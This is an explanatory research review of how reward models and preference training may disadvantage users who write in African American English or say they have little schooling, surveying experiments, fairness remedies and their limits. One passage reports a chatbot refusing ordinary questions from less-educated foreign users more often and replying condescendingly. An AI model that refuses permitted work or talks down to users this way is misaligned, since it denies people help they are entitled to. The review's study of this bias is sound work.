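No published study appears to have changed the rater pool or the guidelines and then measured how a reward model scores answers to dialect prompts. Ali and colleagues came closest by training separate models on feedback from different groups. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time.

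The researchers then used DPO to train seven base models on ratings from one group at a time, with the same number of ratings from each group. On emotional awareness, models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 percentage points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 5.0 points better than those trained on conservative participants' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on female participants' ratings scored 3.4 points better than those trained on male participants' ratings. These results depend on how GPT-4o-mini, which did the scoring, assesses emotional awareness and toxicity, and its assessments may suit some groups more than others.

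So the choice of raters can change a trained model's behaviour by a few points, even when everyone rates the same answers. But agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The prompts also didn't vary in dialect, so the study can't show whether Black raters would have chosen different answers for users who write in AAE.

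### When a minority of raters changes the result

Suppose that, for a dialect question, most raters choose answer A with probability p, and a minority with share m of the ratings choose it with probability q. Given enough records, Bradley–Terry training fits the overall proportion:

fitted chance of A = (1 − m) · p + m · q

The minority changes which answer the reward model puts first only if its share exceeds

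m* = (p − 0.5) / (p − q)

The table applies this to three cases. In the first two, a few raters nearly always choose a refusal over the helpful answer A when the user writes in AAE, because the dialect sounds threatening to them. In the third, most raters misread "He been ate. Can he take it now?", and only the AAE speakers reliably choose A, which says yes.

| Case | Most raters choose A | Minority chooses A | Fitted chance of A if the minority is 10% | Share needed to change the order |
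|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is clearly better | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 34% |
| The answers are nearly tied | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Most raters misread the dialect | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 31% |

A small group of prejudiced raters thus has little effect when one answer is clearly better. The gap shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.67, and best-of-n selection still picks A. When the answers are close, a tenth of the ratings can erase the majority's preference. If the hostile raters distrust every user equally, they make A less likely to be chosen after mainstream prompts too, and much of the difference between dialects disappears.

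In the third, more worrying case, the reward model learns the wrong answer because it averages the ratings correctly, and the raters who could correct it are too few to change the result. The first study in *Annotators with Attitudes* deliberately recruited a diverse group, and 13% of its participants were Black. If a pool had that share of AAE speakers and each record went to a random rater, it would fall well short of the 31% needed. Taking a majority vote among three raters per record would lower the fitted chance of the right answer from 0.37 to about 0.31 in the 10% case. A developer could instead send dialect prompts to people who speak the dialect, which raises m for those prompts without changing the rest of the pool.

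A rater's influence on how the model scores answers to dialect prompts depends on their share of the ratings for those prompts. If only 60 of a dataset's 100,000 records are in AAE and three people split them evenly, one unusual rater supplies a third of the evidence. Having few dialect records therefore increases the effect of each rater's judgement.

### Whom reward models agree with

If the rater pool shapes reward models, the models should agree more with people who resemble the raters. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this indirectly with PRISM. They turned each participant's judgments into pairs of answers, counted how often nine reward models preferred the same answer as the participant, and compared the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

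For English proficiency, the difference ranged from 4.2 to 11.1 percentage points across the nine models but was statistically significant for only four, perhaps because few participants reported weak English. For education, it ranged from 2.5 to 6.0 points and was significant for two. The results were most consistent for ethnicity, where the difference ranged from 3.5 to 8.4 points and was significant for every model.

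Participants in different groups asked different questions, saw different answers and said they valued different things. Black participants, for instance, gave more weight to creativity and personalization. Any of these differences could make a reward model agree less with a group, even if the model ignored how people write. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause may be an uneven distribution of raters around the world, since companies hire in places with good English and low wages. That is plausible, but they had no data on the raters behind the nine models. They report that two reward models built on Mistral 7B but trained on different preference data had gaps by English proficiency of 11.1 and 6.6 points, which suggests that the data matters.

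A study of opinions fits the rater explanation less well. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score each possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of respondents. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, which is not what one would expect if the models had absorbed the opinions of well-educated professionals.

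The match may be partly an artefact. When a reward model gives all the options similar scores, the percentages are nearly even and so resemble the answers of any evenly divided group. The rankings of education groups also varied more between models (an average rank correlation of 0.42) than the rankings of income groups did (0.91). And a reward model whose scores match someone's views on public policy could still score answers lower when that person misspells a question.

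Elle also added a description of the target group to the prompt, in three formats. This had little effect, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the description. Raters in the 2019 tweet experiment changed their labels when they learned the dialect, but a reward model's scores may not adjust in a similar way when the prompt says who the user is.

### The model underneath

Reward models trained on the same raters' judgments can still disagree if they start from language models with different tendencies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by scoring one-word answers to prompts like the "greatest thing ever" question that Yang later used for dialect words. Across ten released reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement and independence, such as "success", higher than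 those built on Google's Gemma did. The Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The Llama and Gemma language models showed the same contrast before any reward training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on each base model, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never disappeared. On another dataset, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. The difference also persisted in a released pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although their special training method may have preserved it.

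This is the best evidence that raters aren't responsible for everything a reward model prefers, since the raters were the same for both bases. The researchers tested values, not dialect. But a base model's reaction to AAE could survive training in the same way, and probably more easily, because so few comparisons involve AAE. Yang's finding that two AI2 reward models, one built on a base model and the other on its instruct version, had opposite dialect gaps also fits this explanation. It is unknown how many dialect comparisons a developer would need to override such a reaction, and the figure of 100,000 general comparisons doesn't help estimate that number.

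### Labels from models and automatic checks

When language models label the preference data, their mistakes replace those of human raters. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. A single model that labels everything has a share of 100% in the mixture calculation above. Human raters who don't know a dialect will guess in different ways, so some of their mistakes cancel out. A model that interprets "He been ate" as "He has just eaten" is likely to repeat the mistake across records, and adding more records only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer. Using several labelling models would help only if they interpreted the dialect differently.

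Other preference data has no rater. In mathematics, as Lambert describes, a developer can mark a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected, so nobody's opinion of the user can affect the record. In Yang's pooled results, the largest dialect gap was in programming, where developers can also check many answers by running them. If the reward models learned programming mainly from such checks, raters' attitudes are unlikely to explain that gap, and the base model or the accidental penalty for unusual prompts is a more likely explanation.

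## What happens to a model trained on these scores

A difference in scores affects users only if training passes it on to the chatbot. Demir and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment by training a model on a reward model's scores and measuring how the trained model's answers changed. Their matched prompts differed in a word for race or gender, not in dialect. Studies of dialect have mostly compared models before and after several kinds of training combined, or measured which traits a model associates with a speaker, so they are weaker evidence of how training on the scores affects a model.

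### What ordinary training did

The experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model not yet trained as a chatbot. The researchers first trained it on conversations that never refer to a person, using 10,000 prompts, to avoid teaching it anything about groups. They then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps on pairs of prompts that call for the same answer, such as a question about saving money asked once by "a white person" and once by "a black person". The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had given identical answers higher scores after "white" and "male" prompts.

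Training raised the reward on separate prompts that don't mention anyone, so the answers improved by the reward model's standard. But the model also began to treat the groups less equally. DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, measures how much the odds of "yes" change with the person's race or gender. Ordinary GRPO widened this gap. On another benchmark, Difference Awareness, it also lowered accuracy on the questions whose correct answer treats both groups equally.

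Three LLM judges rated the written answers on four qualities: whether the substance would stay the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same ability, whether its tone was neutral, and whether it avoided unrequested remarks about the group. Ordinary GRPO lowered all four ratings. Each judge saw only one answer and had to imagine the other version of the prompt. Agreement between judges was low after correction for chance (0.26, where 1 is perfect). The researchers averaged over many answers, which reduces noise but would not remove a mistake the judges share.

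A third benchmark, BBQ, did not show the problem. Its multiple-choice questions test whether a model uses stereotypes to answer, and the model did better on them after GRPO than before. A developer who looked only at BBQ would have concluded that training had made the model fairer.

GRPO could not prevent this, because it cancels a shift in scores only when the shift is the same for every answer to a prompt. Suppose that after the "white" prompt, a plain answer about saving scores 2.3 and an answer that recommends Black-owned banks scores 1.9. After the "black" prompt, the plain answer scores 1.8 and the other scores 2.0. GRPO removes the difference in average score between the two prompts, but it still rewards the plain answer after the "white" prompt and the one that recommends Black-owned banks after the "black" prompt.

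The policy seems to have learned this kind of tailoring. Demir and colleagues scored two sets of answers under each group's prompt. One set was written for that group, and the other was written for the other group, with the words naming that other group swapped. The two sets scored almost the same before GRPO, but afterwards the answers written for the group in the prompt scored higher.

The researchers measured the same model before and after this training, so the experiment is good evidence that the training made it less even-handed. It is weaker evidence about how much of the change came from the reward model's reaction to race and gender, because no run used a reward model without that reaction. The starting model was even-handed partly because it was unhelpful. Fuller answers have more room to differ, so any reward that encouraged fuller answers might have caused some of the change.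 But changing only how the scores were used slowed the change, which suggests that the scores contributed to it.

### Four attempts to keep the answers alike

Demir and colleagues tried four remedies, each of which links the two prompts in a pair, x and x′. Response Matching compares the policy's next-token probabilities under the two prompts at every step of an answer, given the same text so far, and penalises the difference. This did well on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much less well on written answers. In one pair of answers about long-term saving, the white user was told that race "has no bearing" on the goal, while the black user was sent to Black-owned organisations and churches.

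The predictions for that pair were very similar at each step, but small differences add up. If one prompt adds a 0.5% chance per token of a remark about race, a 400-token answer will contain at least one about 87% of the time. After that remark, the two answers no longer have the same preceding text, so they can diverge further. The penalty also applies to harmless differences, such as "he" in place of "she".

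The other three remedies compare scores instead of wording, and two of them use a swap function, τ, which exchanges the words for one group with those for the other. It turns "The female patient should schedule a follow-up" into the same sentence about a male patient. Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and trains on the average:

paired reward = ½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

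Averaging an answer's scores under the two prompts reduces its advantage if it scores well only under its own prompt. But the average does not penalise a difference between the two scores, so an answer with scores of 10 and 2 still beats one with 5 and 5. Averaging reduced stereotypes and differences in substance, but the model began to add whole paragraphs about race or gender. The researchers suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts.

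Reward Expectation Matching penalises a difference between the average scores for the two prompts. If μ is the average score of the policy's answers to x, and μ′ the average for x′, the method tries to make this quantity small:

½ (μ − μ′)²

In practice, it adds a correction to each answer's GRPO reward. For the prompt with the higher average, the correction is

−α · (gap between the two averages) · (the answer's score − the average of the other answers to that prompt)

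and for the other prompt the sign is reversed. The researchers set α to 0.1. If the gap is 0.5 points and an answer scores 1 point above the others, it loses 0.05 under the higher-scoring prompt and gains 0.05 under the lower-scoring one. To avoid biasing the update, they leave an answer's own score out when they estimate the gap for it.

This method is weak because scores under different prompts share no fixed scale. Even if the policy answered both versions identically, the method would still measure the reward model's own gap of about 0.24 points and make the best answers to the "white" prompt less likely. After training, the DiscrimEval gap was far larger than in the starting model, and the answers still differed in substance.

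Transformed Reward Expectation Matching avoids the problem by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt. It asks, for instance, whether answers written for men would score as well as answers written for women if they referred to a woman. With y for answers to x, y′ for answers to x′, and E for an average over the policy's answers, it minimises

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

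Anything the reward model adds to every score under a prompt cancels within each bracket. The judges rated this version highest, and its remaining faults were mostly disclaimers and unrequested comments.

These gains came with little loss of reward, since all the methods reached similar rewards on prompts that mention no one. Strengthening the correction by doubling α to 0.2 in the transformed version narrowed the DiscrimEval gap further but lowered the reward, the accuracy on Difference Awareness and the judges' ratings.

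None of the four remedies kept the model as even-handed as it was at the start. Even with the transformed version, answers written for the group in the prompt ended up 0.41 to 0.97 points ahead of those written for the other group, compared with almost nothing before GRPO. When Demir and colleagues made the training data more realistic by mixing in prompts that mention no one and pairs for which race or gender does matter, the DiscrimEval gap grew as large with the remedies they tested as without them. The transformed version also got fewer questions right when the correct answer treats the groups differently. The judges still preferred its written answers to those from ordinary GRPO, whether or not the pair called for equal treatment.

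### What would have to change for dialect

For race and gender, the swap function τ is a list of words with some rules, for instance to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his", and to leave "Black Friday" and "White House" alone. No such list could convert an answer into African American English (AAE), and the rule-based converters described earlier often garble long answers. But current chatbots nearly always reply to AAE in mainstream English, so τ can usually leave the answer as it is, and the reward model can score identical text under both prompts.

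Only the prompts then need two versions, which AAE speakers can write before training starts, as they did for ReDial. The exceptions are prompts whose answers quote the user, correct the user's grammar or use dialect at the user's request. A developer could train on these prompts with the ordinary reward, as Demir and colleagues did for pairs in which the person's group matters.

Dialect is harder to correct for because it can affect whether the policy understands the question. Changing "male" to "female" leaves a question equally clear, but a policy may misread "He been ate" and give the wrong advice. Its answers to dialect questions would then be worse, and the matching methods can close that gap by making its answers to mainstream questions worse too. If answers average 2.0 points for mainstream questions and 1.5 for dialect ones, lowering the first average to 1.5 satisfies the matching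 term just as well as raising the second to 2.0. The ordinary reward discourages lowering either average, but applying the correction only to the answers to dialect questions would be safer.

The reward model may misread the question too. The transformed method makes one comparison under the dialect prompt and one under the mainstream prompt. A reward model that misreads the dialect prompt might prefer answers that share its misreading, but it is more likely to recognise the right answer under the mainstream prompt. There was no reason to trust one comparison more than the other for race and gender, but for dialect a developer has good reason to rely mainly on the mainstream one, at least for questions with a correct answer.

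The pairs would also need new labels. Most matched questions in AAE and mainstream English should get the same answer, but training a model to ignore low-literacy spelling would remove useful adaptation to the reader along with any unfair treatment. Leaving out conversations that refer to people would not give a developer a neutral starting model, because a base model may already react to the dialect itself.

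### Prejudice about speakers

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that preference training leaves dialect prejudice in place, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They put a tweet written in either AAE or mainstream English into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be", and measured how likely a model was to continue with adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". These prompts never mentioned race, so they could compare this covert prejudice with what the same models generated about Black people when a prompt named them.

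All the models tested associated African American English (AAE) with worse traits than they associated with Black people when race was named explicitly. The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. In trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in mainstream English.

To study the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with the group from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named Black people, the average rose from −0.221 to 1.047. When the only clue was AAE, it barely moved, from −1.146 to −1.029. (The journal article prints the first figure without its minus sign, but the reported test result fits only the negative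 value in the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024).)

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides overt racism but leaves covert racism intact. The figures fit that conclusion, but they compare two released models, not one model before and after a single change. They also don't show that human feedback made covert prejudice worse, because the gap between overt and covert prejudice grew as overt prejudice fell. One likely reason covert prejudice remained, which the researchers give, is that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

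In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in three ways. The first two used DPO and a related method called ORPO. The third used RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model and compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt.

Their association score is the average logarithm of how many times more likely a word is after AAE than after mainstream English, so a positive score means the model associates the word more with AAE. The table gives their average scores for unfavourable and favourable traits. The last two columns, calculated from their results, give the score for unfavourable traits minus the score for favourable ones, and the score for low-prestige jobs minus the score for high-prestige ones. A positive difference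 means the model associates AAE more with unfavourable traits or low-prestige jobs.

| Model | Unfavourable traits | Favourable traits | Difference, traits | Difference, jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 0.353 | 0.230 | 0.123 | 0.103 |
| After DPO | 0.551 | 0.238 | 0.313 | 0.432 |
| After ORPO | 0.606 | 0.371 | 0.235 | 0.118 |
| After RLOO | 0.426 | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.110 |
| Meta's own chat version | 0.152 | −0.029 | 0.181 | 0.159 |

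Barnhart and colleagues stress that training changed little about the overall pattern, in which AAE is associated with both very good and very bad traits. But the bias towards bad traits grew in every case. Before training, AAE raised the probability of unfavourable traits by about 13% more than that of favourable ones, and after DPO by about 37% more. The table gives no margins of error for its averages, so the small increases after RLOO could be noise, though the larger ones after DPO are less likely to be.

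Of the three runs, only the RLOO run used a separate reward model. The paper's main text and appendix name different reward models for it. The average score of the trained model's answers rose from 0.062 to 0.064 under one and fell from −6.84 to −7.10 under the other. The run was a weak test because training that at most barely raised the reward could hardly have passed on much of the reward model's bias.

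Adding dialect to the training data did not solve the problem either. The researchers had GPT-3.5 translate the prompts and answers in 74,806 records into AAE, then trained Llama on the translations with DPO. Llama then associated traits in general more strongly with AAE, but the pattern of good and bad traits persisted. That is not surprising, because each record still compares two answers in the same dialect, so the data gives a model no evidence that a person who writes in AAE is as intelligent as one who doesn't, or that both should get the same answer.

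These experiments measure what a model associates with a speaker. A chatbot could associate African American English (AAE) with laziness and still give an AAE speaker a good recipe. The associations matter more directly when a model judges people, as in hiring. For a chatbot, they are a reason to check its answers to questions written in dialect, but they can't replace that check.

### Gaps between national varieties of English

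Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, measured performance instead of prejudice. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The models read each transcript up to just before the correct guess and tried to name the word. The researchers tested models at several stages of development, so they could see when a difference between the varieties appeared.

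Most of the accuracy gap between varieties appeared before preference training. The Mistral base model correctly guessed about 8% of the words in every variety. Developers usually teach such a model to answer questions by training it on example conversations. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, doesn't use a reward model. The table gives the increase in accuracy, in percentage points, for two models fine-tuned from Mistral.

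| Model | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Preference training then changed the results much less. Training Mistral SFT with DPO, which produced Zephyr, significantly raised accuracy on American English. Training OpenChat with a reward model and reinforcement learning, which produced Starling, had no significant effect on any variety, so the run that used a reward model added no clear gap between varieties.

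Fine-tuning may also have exposed differences that were already there, because a model that guesses only 8% of the words correctly cannot score 17 points lower on one variety than on another. The transcripts are also not matched pairs, so the Indian games may have been harder for reasons unrelated to dialect. Fine-tuning improved the model for speakers of all three varieties, but most for Americans.

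Ryan and colleagues also found a case in which a reward model's bias did not carry over to the language model trained on its scores. They had Starling's reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched American opinion polls, with a rank correlation of 0.926 for a 2017 poll. But the language model's preferences did not shift to match this ranking and stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. The researchers suggest that questions like these did not come up in training, so the reward model's ranking of countries never affected an update.

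This result is compatible with Demir and colleagues' finding, since their training prompts all named a race or gender, which gave the reward model's response to those terms many chances to affect the policy. For dialect, it means that the mix of training prompts matters as much as the reward model. If a developer trains on almost no AAE prompts, a bias that appears only after AAE has little direct effect on the policy. But the policy also gets little training in answering AAE users well, and adding AAE prompts to correct that would give the bias more influence. It would be sensible to test the reward model on dialect before adding them.

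### Users who say they have little schooling

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether chatbots answer less accurately when the user seems less educated, less fluent in English or foreign. They put a short user biography before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. In one biography, "Alexei", who has had little schooling, writes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" They tested GPT-4, the 2024 version of Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, which are much older than the chatbots people use now.

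On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little schooling and for those with weaker English. Claude Opus also refused to answer foreign users with little schooling almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 almost never refused. Some of Claude Opus's refusals were openly condescending, such as a reply to one of these users that a technical question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

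Most of these biographies changed the user's background and writing style together, so we can't tell from them which one mattered. In a further test, the researchers kept the language of the biographies very similar and changed the stated education and country. The table gives the percentage of science questions that each model answered correctly.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
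|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, little schooling | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, little schooling | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the American with little schooling than for the highly educated American, but the gap between the two Iranians was 25.5 points. Refusals count as failures here, so these drops may include refusals as well as wrong answers. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama did worse with every biography than with none, and better for the American with little schooling than for the highly educated one. Its losses seem to come from having a biography in the prompt at all.

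Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback may be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uninformed. Raters may also discourage a model from answering users it might mislead. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. It also never changed writing style alone, so it is better evidence about the effect of what users say about themselves than about the effect of how they write. Yang's results are more relevant to dialect. The later GPT-5.5 still solved about three percentage points fewer problems in AAE than in mainstream English.

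### Why finished models don't reveal the cause

A chatbot that serves AAE speakers worse may have learned to do so at any stage of training. Its base model may have been trained on little AAE, its fine-tuning examples may all have been in mainstream English, or its safety training may have made it more cautious with unfamiliar phrasing. The reward model is only one possible cause, and the final gap doesn't show whether reinforcement learning widened it. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions in mainstream English and 82% of questions in AAE after fine-tuning, and 93% and 86% after reinforcement learning. The released chatbot has a gap of 7 points, but training on the reward model's scores helped narrow it from 8.

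Comparisons between companies' chatbots are even harder to interpret. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 differ in their base models, data, raters and safety policies, so their different reactions to the Iranian biographies could have many causes. Comparisons of one company's models over time, such as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, have the same weakness. Demir and colleagues and Barnhart and colleagues removed most of these alternatives by starting from one model and changing only the training. Even then, the reward model and the choice of training prompts jointly affect the result. For instance, when Zang and colleagues trained policies on altered text, they changed the answers as well as adding typing errors to the prompts.

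### Correcting the reward model

A developer can try to remove the bias from the reward model itself instead of changing how the policy learns from the scores. Choi and colleagues train the reward model under a fairness constraint. Demir and colleagues describe this work as limiting how much less fair a policy trained on that model can become. *Beyond Reward Hacking* adds a penalty that makes the reward model's internal representation of a text independent of a chosen attribute.

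Both approaches require knowing which records have the attribute, which is difficult for dialect. Software that estimates dialect is imprecise, and preference datasets contain so little AAE that a constraint on it would rest on few examples. Independence can also remove too much information. If most of the AAE prompts in a dataset are about music and most of the mainstream ones are about work, removing information about dialect also removes some information about the subject. Matched pairs would avoid this, because the two versions share a subject.

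A cheaper method leaves the reward model's training alone. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit the list of numbers, h, from which a finished reward model calculates its score. They collect pairs of texts that differ in one feature, such as the same answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure", and average h over each set. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p for that feature. They then remove whatever part of h lies along it:

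h_new = h − (p · h) p

Before the correction, expressing uncertainty in the correct answer lowered the accuracy of the five reward models the researchers tested by an average of 22.6%. The correction reduced this bias in all five and also worked for biases about an answer's length and position. It did not significantly lower accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. It worked poorly for more complex biases, such as a preference for agreeing with the user, and the researchers expect fairness biases to be among these.

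For dialect, each pair could be the same answer after a mainstream question and after its AAE version. If the reward model's last layer is linear, as it usually is, removing the direction between them brings the average score gap on those pairs to exactly zero. That would help a developer who filters training data by a fixed cut-off. But the edit mainly removes the average shift, which doesn't affect GRPO anyway. Rankings change because of differences that vary from answer to answer, and the edit removes only the part of those differences that lies along the same direction.

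Fein and colleagues also found that corrections can overshoot. The developers of several recent reward models chose their data to stop the models from favouring long answers, and some of these models now give correct answers lower scores for being long. A developer who corrects a penalty on dialect would need to check that the reward model does not then score answers to dialect questions too high.

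### Changing what the reward model reads

The most direct remedy is to let the policy answer the user's own words but give the reward model a mainstream version of the question. In the earlier example, answer A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0 after the mainstream question, but A scores 1.2 and B scores 1.4 after the dialect one. With rewriting, the reward model gives A 2.0 and B 1.0 for both users, so training favours A in both cases. Reward Symmetrization would average each answer's scores under the two prompts, giving A 1.6 and B 1.2, which also favours A but by a smaller margin.

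Rewriting prompts can also teach the policy to understand dialect. If the policy misreads the AAE question, its answer will score badly against a correct mainstream version, even if the reward model would have misread the original. All the answers to a prompt can share one rewrite, so a developer can make it before training, which leaves time for a speaker of the dialect to check it.

That check matters because a wrong rewrite does more damage in training than when a judge grades a single answer. Every update on that prompt pushes the policy towards the wrong advice. Prompts where the user's spelling or grammar should affect the answer, such as requests for corrections, would have to keep their original wording.

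A developer who has a mainstream version of each dialect question can also train the policy without a reward model, by teaching it to answer the dialect question the way it already answers the mainstream one. Demir and colleagues describe several such methods, developed for other biases, and object that they require a version of the prompt without the biasing information and a model that already answers that version well. When paired prompts differ by race or gender, neither version is neutral. With dialect, the mainstream question usually gets the better answer, so that answer can serve as the training target when both users need the same thing. The method would also copy any mistakes in that answer, and it would not help people who need a different one.
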